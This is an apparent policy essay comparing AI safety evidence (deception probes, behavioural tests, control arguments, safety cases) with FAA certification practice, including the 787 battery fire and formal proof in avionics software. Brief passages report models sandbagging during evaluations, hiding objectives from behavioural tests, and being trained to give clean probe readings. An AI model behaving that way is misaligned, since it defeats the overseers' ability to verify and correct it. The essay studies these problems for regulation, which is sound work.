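# How regulators could come to accept new kinds of evidence about AI safety

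## What does it mean to accept a new kind of evidence?

Safety regulators judge most products from evidence that the maker supplies. For an airplane or a medical device, rules and official guidance usually specify in advance which tests the maker should run and what counts as a pass. Sometimes a maker offers a kind of evidence that no rule covers, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give it. Aviation and medical device authorities have procedures for this. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because researchers are developing ways to study a model beyond observing its behavior.

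Suppose a company wants to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a regulator asks for proof that the model does not deceive its users. The company submits the usual evidence, which is the model's answers to several thousand test questions. It also submits a measurement from a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers passing through the model's layers as it composes an answer to estimate whether that answer is deceptive. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The regulator's rules don't cover this kind of measurement. The regulator could accept it in place of some other test, or treat it only as background information.

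### Requirement, means of compliance, evidence and credit

Four things are easy to run together here, and an airplane wing helps to keep them apart.

A *requirement* is what a regulator says must be true of the product. For example, the US rule on the strength of small airplanes (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires the structure to support limit loads without detrimental permanent deformation or interference with safe operation, and to support ultimate loads. Limit loads are the heaviest that designers expect the airplane to meet in service. Ultimate loads add a margin. For large airplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets them at 1.5 times the limit loads and requires the structure to hold for at least three seconds. The small-airplane rule doesn't specify how to prove that a wing is strong enough.

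A *means of compliance* is the method by which an applicant (the company seeking approval) shows that its product meets a requirement. A wing maker can bolt the wing into a rig and pull on it with jacks until the load reaches the required level, or its engineers can calculate the stresses with a computer model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, uses the term somewhat inconsistently. A draft FAA circular sorts means of compliance into design review, testing, analysis and inspection. In a circular on small airplanes, the FAA (2017) reserves the phrase for a detailed design standard and calls the test or analysis itself a "method of compliance". The draft's broader sense is easier to apply to AI. The 2017 circular describes a means of compliance as "one method, but not the only method", which holds for both senses.

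*Evidence* is what the method produces, such as strain readings, the load at which the wing broke, or a set of calculated stresses. A respectable method can produce poor evidence. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on how to show that a large airplane is strong enough, has reviewers consider whether the test loads and specimen represented the real loads and airplane, and how the results compared with the engineers' predictions. If the results differ from the predictions, the applicant should find out why, even if the wing survived.

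*Credit* is the weight the regulator gives the evidence, and it can be measured in practice by which other tests or analyses the evidence may replace. In the wing example, the amount of credit can vary widely. When a design uses materials or load paths unlike anything the maker has tested before, calculation replaces little, and the FAA normally expects new strength tests up to limit and ultimate load. When the wing resembles one that has already passed, the maker can rely on the old tests and add a few new ones, which may be needed if, for example, the rib spacing changes. When the new wing is nearly identical, with somewhat thicker parts and larger fasteners to carry a heavier airplane, the old tests alone may be enough to support the calculation. The software and equations could be the same in every case, but the credit differs because the regulator knows more about some wings than others.

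This is not a ranking with physical tests at the top. The FAA regards proof by testing alone as impractical in most cases, so calculation supplies much of the data. Test results also need interpretation, because one strong specimen does not prove that every later copy will be as strong. If a maker relies only on tests for a flight structure with a single load path, where no other part can take over the load, it has to raise the test loads to allow for variation in the material. For metals, it may multiply the loads by 1.15 instead of doing a fuller analysis.

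The same distinctions apply to the AI company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one possible requirement, that the yearly probability of a system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. At that rate, such an event would happen once every ten million years on average, so nobody can check the requirement by waiting, and any means of compliance has to be indirect. The probe is one possible means of compliance, and its readings on this particular model are the evidence. The open question is how much credit to give those readings.

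Credit also depends on who produced the evidence and how. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades safeguards on four levels. At the lowest level, the safeguard exists and the company has a record of it. At the second, someone has reviewed its design. At the third, measurements show that it meets thresholds fixed in advance. At the highest, an independent party has verified those measurements, so a team that tests its own safeguard cannot reach this level however good the results. These levels help grade confidence in a safeguard, but to give credit, a regulator would still have to decide what a safeguard at each level allows a company to leave out.

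A regulator accepts a new kind of evidence when it lets that evidence count toward its decisions. It can accept stress calculations as a method and still reject a particular calculation that contains mistakes. It can also accept a calculation and conclude from it that a wing is too weak.

### The kinds of evidence about an AI model

In a *behavioural evaluation*, testers judge a model by its outputs alone. They give it questions or tasks, or attack it with prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour, and record what it does. This is AI's closest equivalent to the loading rig, but a model, unlike a wing, can behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations, known as sandbagging.

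*Interpretability evidence* comes from a model's internal computations. The probe is one example. Another is activation patching, in which researchers alter the activity of particular components and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Interpretability resembles stress calculation in that both look inside the object, but structural engineers have standard formulas whose limits they understand. Interpretability techniques, as Bengio and colleagues note, rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. A later section covers how well they perform on frontier models.

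*Control evidence* supports the claim that the safeguards around a model would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this claim from inability and trustworthiness. Inability means that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and trustworthiness means that it could, but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A company making a control argument doesn't have to show either, so it might concede that a model with unrestricted internet access could develop a weapon of mass destruction, and then show that monitoring would stop the model. To test such a claim, a red team (people who play the adversary) assumes that the model or its users will follow the best strategy available to them, and tries to beat the safeguards. The counterpart on the airplane would be a device in the flight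 controls that keeps the pilot from overloading the wing.

Control evidence and interpretability evidence are not fully interchangeable. According to Seth and Sankarapu, control bounds the risk if a deployment protocol holds, while evidence about a model's internals bounds it if the model has a certain property. Showing that a company's monitoring works does not show that its model is honest, or vice versa.

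A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from safety engineering, which limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, its objectives, the arguments that the system meets those objectives, and the evidence for the arguments. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The company with the probe would have to write down each step between "the probe rarely fired" and "the model does not deceive users", including the awkward step that deception in real use resembles the deception in the probe's training examples. A reviewer could then challenge that step, though it is less certain that reviewers do so in practice. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners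 think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence for it. They also report that critics blame safety cases for a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

### Why the purpose matters

A tool's *context of use* is the purpose and limits within which someone has shown it to work. No method is reliable in every context. For example, a stress model that matched tests of one metal wing may be badly wrong about a wing with a different layout or material. The FAA treats computer modelling of complex aircraft structures as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. Under the FAA's small-airplane circular, acceptance of a means of compliance depends on whether it suits the particular airplane or technology.

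This matters more in AI, because people put the same tool to very different uses. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. On a test set of 1,000 answers, half of them deceptive, it flags about 480, of which 475 are deceptive. If it instead monitors a million ordinary answers, of which 100 are deceptive, it catches 95 of those but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The probe may still be a useful alarm if somebody checks the flags, but it would be a poor basis for automatically cutting off a user's access. All of this assumes that the laboratory error rates carry over to ordinary use, and a regulator would want evidence that they do.

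Behavioural tests also have limits of this sort. Seth and Sankarapu consider them sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to bound its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. Completing a dangerous task once proves that a model can do it. But a model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same type would not distinguish them.

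Ordinary benchmarks, which are standardised tests of performance, can miss mundane problems too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on benchmarks, which may have measured other things well, stayed close to those of more reliable models.

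Engineers who ask whether an old result still applies to a wing know to compare loads, stresses, geometry and materials. It is much less clear what to compare between two AI models. Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medical device regulation works partly because physics or chemistry bounds the conditions in which the product operates, and that frontier AI does not yet offer anything similar. This limits how far the wing comparison applies to AI, and it makes a narrow context of use both more important and harder to write down.

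### Accepting too early and accepting too late

A regulator that gives a method too much credit too soon creates false assurance. For example, it might let a calculation replace the wing test when the calculation leaves out a way the wing can fail. The airplane then flies with everyone believing it is safe. This can happen even when the method is sound within certain limits, if nobody wrote those limits down.

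Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is. This can easily happen with interpretability evidence. An outside laboratory might rerun a company's honesty probe and get the same number, which would confirm the measurement but not that the model is honest. Technical detail can also make a claim seem more credible than it should. Yoo (2026) found in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* that AI-written audit reports could read plausibly while citing internal evidence from the wrong case. And once a measurement counts as evidence of safety, developers have a reason to optimize for it. A company could train a model to produce clean probe readings, whether or not the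 model becomes more honest.

Waiting too long creates a different problem, because good methods go unused. The wing's maker goes on breaking expensive specimens to learn what it could have calculated. With AI, the harm may go beyond wasted money. If behavioural tests cannot reveal a hidden objective, refusing all interpretability evidence leaves a regulator with less information and no safer alternative. Developers also have less reason to improve a method that regulators won't accept.

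Bengio and colleagues describe a broader version of this bind as the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Regulators probably have more reason to fear acting early, however. If a newly accepted method fails, there may be an accident and an inquiry, with a record that the regulator approved the method, whereas the harm from leaving a good method unused for ten years is hard to trace to anybody's decision. That alone is likely to make officials lean towards delay, even where delay is more dangerous.

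The regulator can give the probe readings partial credit. For example, it could ask for them in addition to all the existing tests, without letting them replace any. That would limit the damage if the probe turns out to be poor, but it would do little for a developer who hoped to save effort.

### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is the continued use of an accepted method after better ones exist. It is a separate problem because even a correct decision can lead to it. For example, a regulator might accept the best stress calculation available. Manufacturers buy the software and train their engineers on it, and the regulator's staff learn to read its output. Some years later a more accurate method appears, but everyone keeps using the old one, which still works about as well as it ever did.

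A new method can go unused even when regulators allow it. The FAA's small-airplane circular expressly allows applicants to propose alternatives, but it warns that the agency may need extra time and effort to coordinate a new means of compliance, and that an accepted one may be quicker. A company with a delivery date will therefore choose the accepted one.

Detailed rules make the problem worse. Buhl and colleagues observe that rules prescribing particular safety practices can go out of date and be hard to change, and that developers then lack an incentive to do better than the rules require. Seth and Sankarapu similarly expect that once governments accept behavioural tests as evidence for claims that such tests cannot support, later AI rules will tend to inherit the same standard. They do not claim to have proved this, but it is plausible, and it would do more harm in a field whose methods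 change within months than in one whose methods change over decades.

Stricter scrutiny at the start does not solve this. It makes false assurance less likely, but it also makes it harder for every later method to gain acceptance, which protects whichever method was accepted first. A regulator's ability to withdraw its acceptance does not help much either. The FAA states in *Proof of Structure* that it will not be bound by the circular if it becomes convinced that following the circular would not produce compliance. That clause covers a method that turns out not to work, but not one that still works when better methods exist.

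## How do aviation authorities certify what their rules did not foresee?

*FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) describes requirements that the FAA proposed in October 2026 for a system that automates rotation, the point in a takeoff when the pilot normally raises the airplane's nose. Aircraft makers bring the FAA unfamiliar features fairly often, and the agency has a standing procedure for deciding what such a feature must do to count as safe. The procedure works well for writing new requirements but helps less in judging a new kind of evidence, which is where the certification of the Boeing 787's batteries went wrong.

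### The procedure in order

Before a new airplane or engine goes into ordinary service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The requirements the design must meet are called its *certification basis*. They start with the general rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, which are in part 25 of the federal aviation regulations for large airplanes and part 33 for engines.

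The FAA then considers whether the general rules fit the design. Under 14 CFR 21.16, it can add requirements if it finds that the rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards because of a novel or unusual design feature. Novelty alone is not enough, since an old rule may work well for a new feature. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787's lithium-ion batteries trace the existing battery rules to 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after a rise in fires and failures of nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion batteries are much more prone to internal failures that make them overheat, and some contain a flammable liquid, which the older types do not. The FAA concluded that the old rules did not adequately cover lithium-ion batteries.

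The FAA and the manufacturer work through the question in an *issue paper*, the agency's written record of the question, the positions taken on it and the agreed means of compliance. An issue paper can settle which requirements apply, how the manufacturer will show that it meets them, or both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later examined the FAA's March 2006 issue paper on the 787 battery. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing stated in the paper that the planned tests would show that the design removed the possibility of internal short circuits.

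The next step is public notice. The FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000) defines a *special condition* as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. US administrative law does not require public comment on a rule for a single product, but the FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comment. It may skip this step if waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on a nearly identical proposal. In those cases, it takes comments when it publishes the final version.

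The final special condition becomes part of the certification basis and binds the manufacturer like any other rule. It applies to one model, and to any later model on the same certificate that has the same feature. Its legal aim is a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, so in principle an unfamiliar feature must be as safe as a familiar one.

### New requirements and new methods

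A special condition fills a gap in the rules. When a design departs from the wording of an existing rule but achieves its purpose, the FAA can instead make an *equivalent level of safety finding*, a finding that other features of the design make up for the departure. For example, the rules call for a traditional magnetic compass in the cockpit. A manufacturer needs such a finding to replace it with an electronic standby instrument fed by a magnetic sensor elsewhere in the airplane. An exemption, by contrast, releases the applicant from a rule.

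The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has very similar procedures. It issues special conditions, makes equivalent safety findings, and calls its issue papers certification review items.

This leaves open what happens when the requirement is old and only the method of proving compliance is new. The FAA uses its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) to warn applicants about features that need special handling, and the list has examples of each situation.

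| What is new | What the FAA uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that no adequate rule covers | Special condition | An airplane body made of composite material, whose occupants must be as safe in a survivable crash as in a metal one |
| A design that achieves a rule's purpose in another way | Equivalent level of safety finding | An electronic standby compass |
| A method of showing that a design meets an existing rule | Issue paper on the means of compliance | Built-in sensors that detect fatigue damage |

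The composite body needs both a special condition, which specifies how well the structure must protect people, and a separate issue paper, which records how the manufacturer will prove that it does. A computer model of a wing may also need an issue paper, even though the strength requirement is an ordinary rule that has existed for decades.

The fatigue sensors are the closest match to the deception probe in the previous section. Airlines have long had inspectors look for cracks by eye or with ultrasonic and X-ray equipment. Sensors inside the structure could supplement those inspections or replace some of them. But the FAA warns that the accepted ways of validating inspection equipment may not be adequate for the sensors, so the applicant may first have to agree on a new way. No new requirement about cracking is needed, but it is still an open question how much credit the sensors should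 get, meaning how much inspection they may replace.

A special condition for a frontier model would have the same limit. It could require that the model not deceive its users, but the regulator would still have to decide whether readings from a probe count as proof.

The public can comment on an FAA special condition, but usually not on the agreement about tests, which may matter just as much to safety. Authorities also sometimes disagree about what a test should show. In impact tests of glass floors and partitions for cabins, for example, EASA allows some particles to fly off, while the FAA allows none.

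### Electric engines, 2019 to 2026

Several companies have brought similar electric engines to the FAA, whose general engine rules date from the mid-1960s and assume that an engine burns fuel. In April 2019 the US company magniX applied for a type certificate for two electric engines, a kind the FAA had never certified. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2021) for them combine old and new requirements, because an electric engine can still catch fire, throw off fragments or lose power, but for different reasons. For instance, a turbine's speed depends on expanding gas, while a controller sets an electric motor's speed through the current. The motor responds faster and can overspeed in ways that a turbine cannot.

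The FAA drew on ASTM International's standard for electric propulsion in small airplanes, F3338-18, for technical criteria but did not adopt the whole standard. Ampaire, a company that commented on the proposal, asked for more of the standard's detail on operating limits, and the FAA declined.

Eleven organizations and two individuals commented, including EASA, the Canadian aviation authority and possible competitors such as Rolls-Royce, GE and Safran. Their comments improved the result. The FAA added temperature, takeoff power and the grade of cooling fluid to the limits that magniX had to declare, and it removed a time limit from a power rating that was supposed to be continuous. The Canadian authority pointed out that the list of limits might still be incomplete, so the FAA required magniX to add any other rating that turned out to be necessary for safe operation, a sensible provision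 for a technology still new to aviation.

These conditions legally covered only two models, as the FAA reminded one commenter, but the agency used them as the starting point for the next applicant. ZeroAvia applied in May 2024 for approval of its ZA601 electric engine, and the FAA proposed conditions in January 2026. It based the final version on the ASTM standard, the magniX conditions and information about ZeroAvia's design. The final conditions, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on March 18. About ten weeks passed between the published proposal and the final conditions, compared with ten months for magniX.

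The procedure does not necessarily speed up with practice, as it took longer for the French company Safran. Safran applied in November 2020 for US recognition of a certificate it was seeking from EASA. The FAA proposed conditions in March 2024 and finished them that December, four years after the application. Safran added two sister models to its application in January 2025, and the FAA extended the conditions to them in January 2026, with the requirements substantively unchanged. Some of these delays may have come from the companies, so the dates are weak evidence about the FAA's speed. But they show that writing requirements product by product can be slow even when there is little left to decide.

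Many of the engine conditions leave the method of proof open. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), which proposes the ZeroAvia requirements, would let the company show compliance on rotor overspeed by "test, validated analysis, or a combination of both." For Safran's control system, existing guidance included acceptable rates of power loss but had been written without considering electric engines. The FAA therefore wrote the condition in terms of performance, so that criteria for electric engines could be set later. Leaving the method open avoids writing an immature one into the requirement, but it postpones the hard decision about which analysis counts as validated.

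### From special conditions to general rules

When the same feature keeps appearing in new products, the FAA in effect issues a general rule one product at a time through special conditions. In its issues list, the agency tells applicants to expect a special condition for side-stick controls, cooktops in the cabin and seats at certain angles, and invites them to propose text similar to recent examples.

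In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write many of these repeated decisions into part 25. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, the proposal covers frequently issued exemptions and special conditions, and would reduce the need for equivalent level of safety findings. Many of the changes concern cabin features, such as exit signs, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers and private jet interiors. Others cover controls for propellers and reverse thrust, and operation without normal electrical power.

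The FAA expects its proposal to lower costs and speed up certification, with safety at least as good as now. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* that manufacturers would also benefit from consistency between the US and Europe. Comments were due on August 25, but the FAA (2026) later extended the period. By mid-September, the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* listed no final rule.

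Airplanes whose automatic flight controls affect the loads on their structure used to need special conditions from the FAA, but many can now comply with a general rule, section 25.302. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed the same change for cybersecurity, with the aim of keeping the level of safety that special conditions already provided.

The main argument for waiting until a condition is routine before making it a general rule is that several manufacturers will already have had to meet it, so the FAA will have seen which words cause disputes and which hazards the first version missed. A general rule also gives a new company the same terms as an established one, without a negotiation.

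A general rule is harder to change than a special condition. The FAA can correct a special condition for the next product, but an error in part 25 stays until the agency completes another rulemaking. How much this adds to lock-in depends on how the rule is worded. One proposed rule would require a means of preventing pilots from moving a propeller power lever too far back in flight, unless the airplane is certified for it. Engineers could choose any device that prevents this. A rule that specified the device, or the test for it, would become outdated much sooner.

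Codification also helps little when a product has no history. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a bill in Congress that aims to improve certification for advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis, even where standards do not yet exist. The FAA still has to make its first decision about such aircraft with little experience to draw on, as it did with the 787.

### The Boeing 787 battery

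On January 7, 2013, a mechanic opened an equipment bay on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport and found heavy smoke and two flames coming from a battery case. The airplane had been in service for less than three weeks. No passengers were on board, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. On January 16 a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the US fleet of 787s.

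The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report on the Boston fire, found that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells had caused *thermal runaway*, an uncontrollable increase in temperature and pressure, which then spread to the other seven cells. Based on its testing and analysis, Boeing had not expected this.

Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent, releasing its contents through its case, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both January events involved venting, and by then the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. That is at least one event per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If Boeing's estimate had been right and failures had been independent, the chance of two or more ventings in 52,000 hours would have been about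 1 in 74,000.

The special conditions that the FAA had written for the battery were fairly demanding. In short, they required the following:

1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and after any reasonably possible failure of the charging or monitoring system. Such a failure must not cause an explosion.
2. The battery's design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.
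3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up in hazardous quantities.
4. The installation must meet the existing fire rules for flammable fluids, which the FAA had not previously applied to batteries.
5. Escaping corrosive fluids or gases must not damage nearby structure, equipment or wiring badly enough to cause a major failure.
6. The heat from a short circuit, in the battery or in a single cell, must not have hazardous effects on the structure or essential systems.
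7. The installation must control the charging rate automatically, and disconnect the battery from the charger if it overheats or fails.
8. The crew must get a warning if a battery needed for safe flight has too little charge for departure.
9. Maintenance instructions must include regular checks of battery capacity, and procedures to keep spare batteries from degrading in storage.

The FAA and Boeing's mistake was accepting inadequate proof that the battery met the conditions. The fire is hard to blame on a missing requirement, because a battery that met condition 2 could not have burned as the Boston battery did, and condition 6 mentions short circuits in individual cells.

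### How a nail test replaced another test

In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese manufacturer, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell heated up and smoke came out of the battery case. The neighboring cells also got hotter but did not vent.

Boeing combined this result with the service record of a similar GS Yuasa cell. It concluded that an internal short circuit would produce smoke, which the airplane's ventilation could handle, and that thermal runaway would not spread to other cells. The certification plan therefore left out an internal short-circuit abuse test, in which engineers force a cell into thermal runaway to see whether the battery contains it. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007.

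In the terms of the previous section, the nail test received a lot of credit, since it replaced a certification test. Yet it was a development test, done to help with the design, and the FAA had not asked for it. The battery was a preproduction version. Its case was not electrically grounded, as it would be in the airplane, and GS Yuasa tested it apart from the charger and the other equipment it would connect to. GS Yuasa also ran the test at a typical temperature for the equipment bay, well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C. The test was reasonable evidence about a cool, isolated battery, but the certification plan relied on it as evidence about a battery installed in an airplane.

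The FAA and Boeing read condition 2 in a way that made the gap harder to notice. According to the NTSB, their representatives testified in 2013 that, at the time of certification, they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Under that belief, protection against overcharging would seem to prove that the battery met the whole requirement. The NTSB found no evidence that the Boston battery had been overcharged.

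The public comment period didn't help either, partly because the FAA published the proposed special conditions in April 2007, about three months after it had approved the plan for meeting them. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to make clear that a battery fire was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that its conditions were already intended to prevent fires, and changed nothing. It was right about the conditions, but the weakness was in a test plan that the FAA had not asked the union about.

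### What the later tests found

In March 2014 the NTSB repeated the nail test on 787 batteries under two other conditions. In the first, it grounded the battery with a wire like the one on the airplane. In the second, it left the battery ungrounded but heated it to 70°C.

| Event | Battery temperature | Grounded? | Runaway spread to other cells? | Electrical arcing to the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
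| GS Yuasa test, 2006 | Typical of the bay in flight | No | No | None reported |
| NTSB test, 2014 | 11–14°C | Yes | No | Yes |
| NTSB test, 2014 | 70°C | No | Yes, to all of them | No |
| Boston fire, 2013 | Not recorded, but consistent with the bay in flight | Yes | Yes, to all of them | Yes |

Each NTSB test reproduced part of the Boston damage. In the grounded battery, current rushed through the ground wire until it melted, and arcing welded the punctured cell to the battery case. In the hot battery, every cell went into runaway. Comparing these results with the 2006 test suggests that grounding explains the arcing and that heat helps the runaway spread, although the batteries were not identical. None of the three tests used a battery that was both hot and grounded. In Boston, the runaway also spread between cells at a temperature where it had stayed in one cell during the tests, so the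 tests don't fully explain that fire.

So it would not have been enough for the FAA to insist on the missing test. A certification test on a cool, ungrounded battery might well have produced the same reassuring result as GS Yuasa's test.

The test result also depends on how the short circuit is caused. The NTSB compared three methods on single cells: a nail, an indentation and a hot pad. At one common point on the cell case, the highest temperature ranged from about 240°C to 375°C depending on the method, and the hot pad produced the highest readings overall. Battery experts had not agreed on which method best imitates a real internal short circuit. The FAA would thus have been asking for an immature test. That is a poor reason to leave the test out, but it means a pass should be interpreted carefully.

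Testing a battery's design also does not show that every battery leaving the factory is safe. When NTSB investigators visited GS Yuasa's plant, they found that welding could leave debris in the cells and that inspections could not reliably detect such defects, which can cause short circuits. The special conditions set many requirements for how the battery should behave, but its safety also depended on oversight that ran from the FAA to Boeing, then to the French contractor Thales, and finally to GS Yuasa.

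### The recommendations and the response

In May 2014 the NTSB made five recommendations to the FAA. Among them, it asked the FAA to develop a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the airplane and under the conditions likely to produce the worst result, and to require that test for new designs. It also asked the FAA to work with government laboratories and standards organizations on reliable ways to start a runaway, and to check how manufacturers had certified lithium-ion batteries already in service. Batteries on Boeing's 777 and 737 and the Airbus A380 were subject to the same special conditions as those on the 787, but each manufacturer had agreed with the FAA on its own methods of compliance.

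In its fifth recommendation, the NTSB went beyond batteries and called for a policy of setting up, where practicable, a panel of independent technical experts to advise on methods of compliance for new technology. FAA staff had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to define the tests. The NTSB accepted that some such reliance is necessary and has historically worked well. But researchers supporting US Department of Energy programs had found as early as 2000 that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could then spread between cells. The NTSB argued that if the FAA had consulted such experts, it might have realized that the 787 needed a short-circuit test.

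The expert panel that the NTSB proposed might have helped, but this is not certain. The FAA had consulted members of a standards committee on the special conditions, and that committee included the US military as well as Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa. The agency also knew that phone makers and the electric vehicle industry had reported safety problems with these batteries. General awareness of the hazard was not enough, and another group of experts could have repeated the same warnings. The NTSB's proposal is more promising because the panel would examine the means of compliance, which public comment had missed.

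Certification can take five years or more, and manufacturers have to settle the design early so they can test it. An expert who correctly points out a problem in the fourth year may be too late to change much. The NTSB therefore wanted the panel to start as early as possible.

The FAA had first responded before the recommendations, in April 2013, when it ordered airlines to install a modified battery before US 787s could fly again. Boeing had changed the battery to limit the effects of a short circuit, put it in a steel enclosure, and added a duct to carry smoke out of the airplane. The safety of the new installation did not depend on the original argument that a runaway would not spread, much as a control argument about an AI model does not depend on the model being trustworthy.

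The requirements have changed less. Under the FAA's 2026 issues list, nearly all rechargeable lithium batteries still need special conditions. In March 2026 the agency issued a set for several Textron business jets that also has nine items, most of which closely resemble the 787's. The condition on heat, which mentioned only short circuits in 2007, now covers any failure of the battery or its cells. The ban on uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure remains.

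The means of compliance have changed more. The issues list refers manufacturers to a draft FAA circular, AC 20-184A, which they can cite in their certification plans instead of working out every method from scratch. This helps later companies with lithium batteries, but it does not bring outside experts into the certification of unfamiliar technologies that have no circular, which is the situation the NTSB's fifth recommendation was meant for.

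## How did mathematical proof earn credit in aircraft software?

Airbus persuaded certification authorities to accept mathematical proof in place of some tests for parts of the A380's software. Engineers call techniques for proving that a program meets its specification *formal methods*. The software standard of the time mentioned them only briefly, but they now have their own detailed guidance, which the FAA and EASA accept. Airbus earned this credit more carefully than Boeing did with the 787 battery's nail test, because it had to show how proof and reviews together would replace the missing tests.

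### How DO-178 works

RTCA, a US standards organization, first published the standard, DO-178, in 1982. It rewrote the text completely as DO-178B in 1992 and revised it more lightly as DO-178C in 2011. The European organization EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12. The FAA's 2017 advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but not the only one.

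The DO-178B standard introduced five software levels, A to E, based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Level A software has to meet the most rigorous objectives, and Level E software has none to meet.

DO-178 does not prescribe one way of writing software. It sets objectives for each stage of the work:

1. Engineers turn the needs of the aircraft system into high-level specifications.
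2. They break these down into low-level specifications, which for Airbus describe individual functions in the program.
3. Programmers write the source code.
4. A compiler translates it into executable code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

(The standard calls the specifications "requirements", but the company writes them, not the regulator.)

Under DO-178B, reviewers and analysts check the specifications and source code, while testers run the executable code on normal and abnormal inputs to see whether it meets the specifications. To show that it has tested enough, the company must have a test for every specification, and the tests together must exercise the structure of the code, which engineers call *structural coverage*. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches some piece of code, either a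 test or a specification is missing, or the code serves no purpose.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work, and that nobody had died because of incorrectly implemented software specifications since DO-178B appeared. Proof therefore had to compete with a method that was expensive but had a very good record.

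### One function, tested and proved

Suppose a function moves a control surface toward the position that the pilot has requested, but by no more than half a degree at a time. It takes the present position `p` and the requested position `r`, both in tenths of a degree, and returns the next position:

```
int next_position(int p, int r) {
    if (r > p + 5) return p + 5;
    if (r < p - 5) return p - 5;
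    return r;
}
```

In a *unit test*, an engineer runs the function on its own with chosen inputs and compares the results with the low-level specification. Three tests are enough to run every line and take each branch both ways:

| Present position | Requested position | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 103 |
| 100 | 200 | 105 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 |

Suppose the programmer had mistakenly ignored the signs of `p` and `r` when comparing them. The faulty function would pass all three tests, again with every line covered. But if the surface were at −100 and the pilot requested −200, the function would return −95, moving the surface the wrong way.

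A careful tester would try negative positions and probably find this mistake, but testers can't try everything. If both positions range from −250 to 250, a computer could quickly run through all 251,001 pairs. Two more inputs with the same range would raise the number of combinations to about 63 billion.

For a proof, an engineer first writes a *function contract*, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. Here the precondition is that `p` and `r` both lie between −250 and 250. The postcondition has three cases:

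- If `r` is greater than `p + 5`, the result is `p + 5`.
- If `r` is less than `p − 5`, the result is `p − 5`.
- Otherwise, the result is `r`.

The proof follows each path through the code. The function takes the first `return` only when `r` is greater than `p + 5`, and the result is then what the first case requires. It takes the second only when `r` is less than `p − 5`, and the result then matches the second case. It takes the third only when `r` is within 5 of `p`, and it then correctly returns `r`. Every permitted pair of inputs takes one of these paths, so the proof covers all of them without anyone having to run the program. The proof would fail for the faulty version because it would have to show that −95 equals −105.

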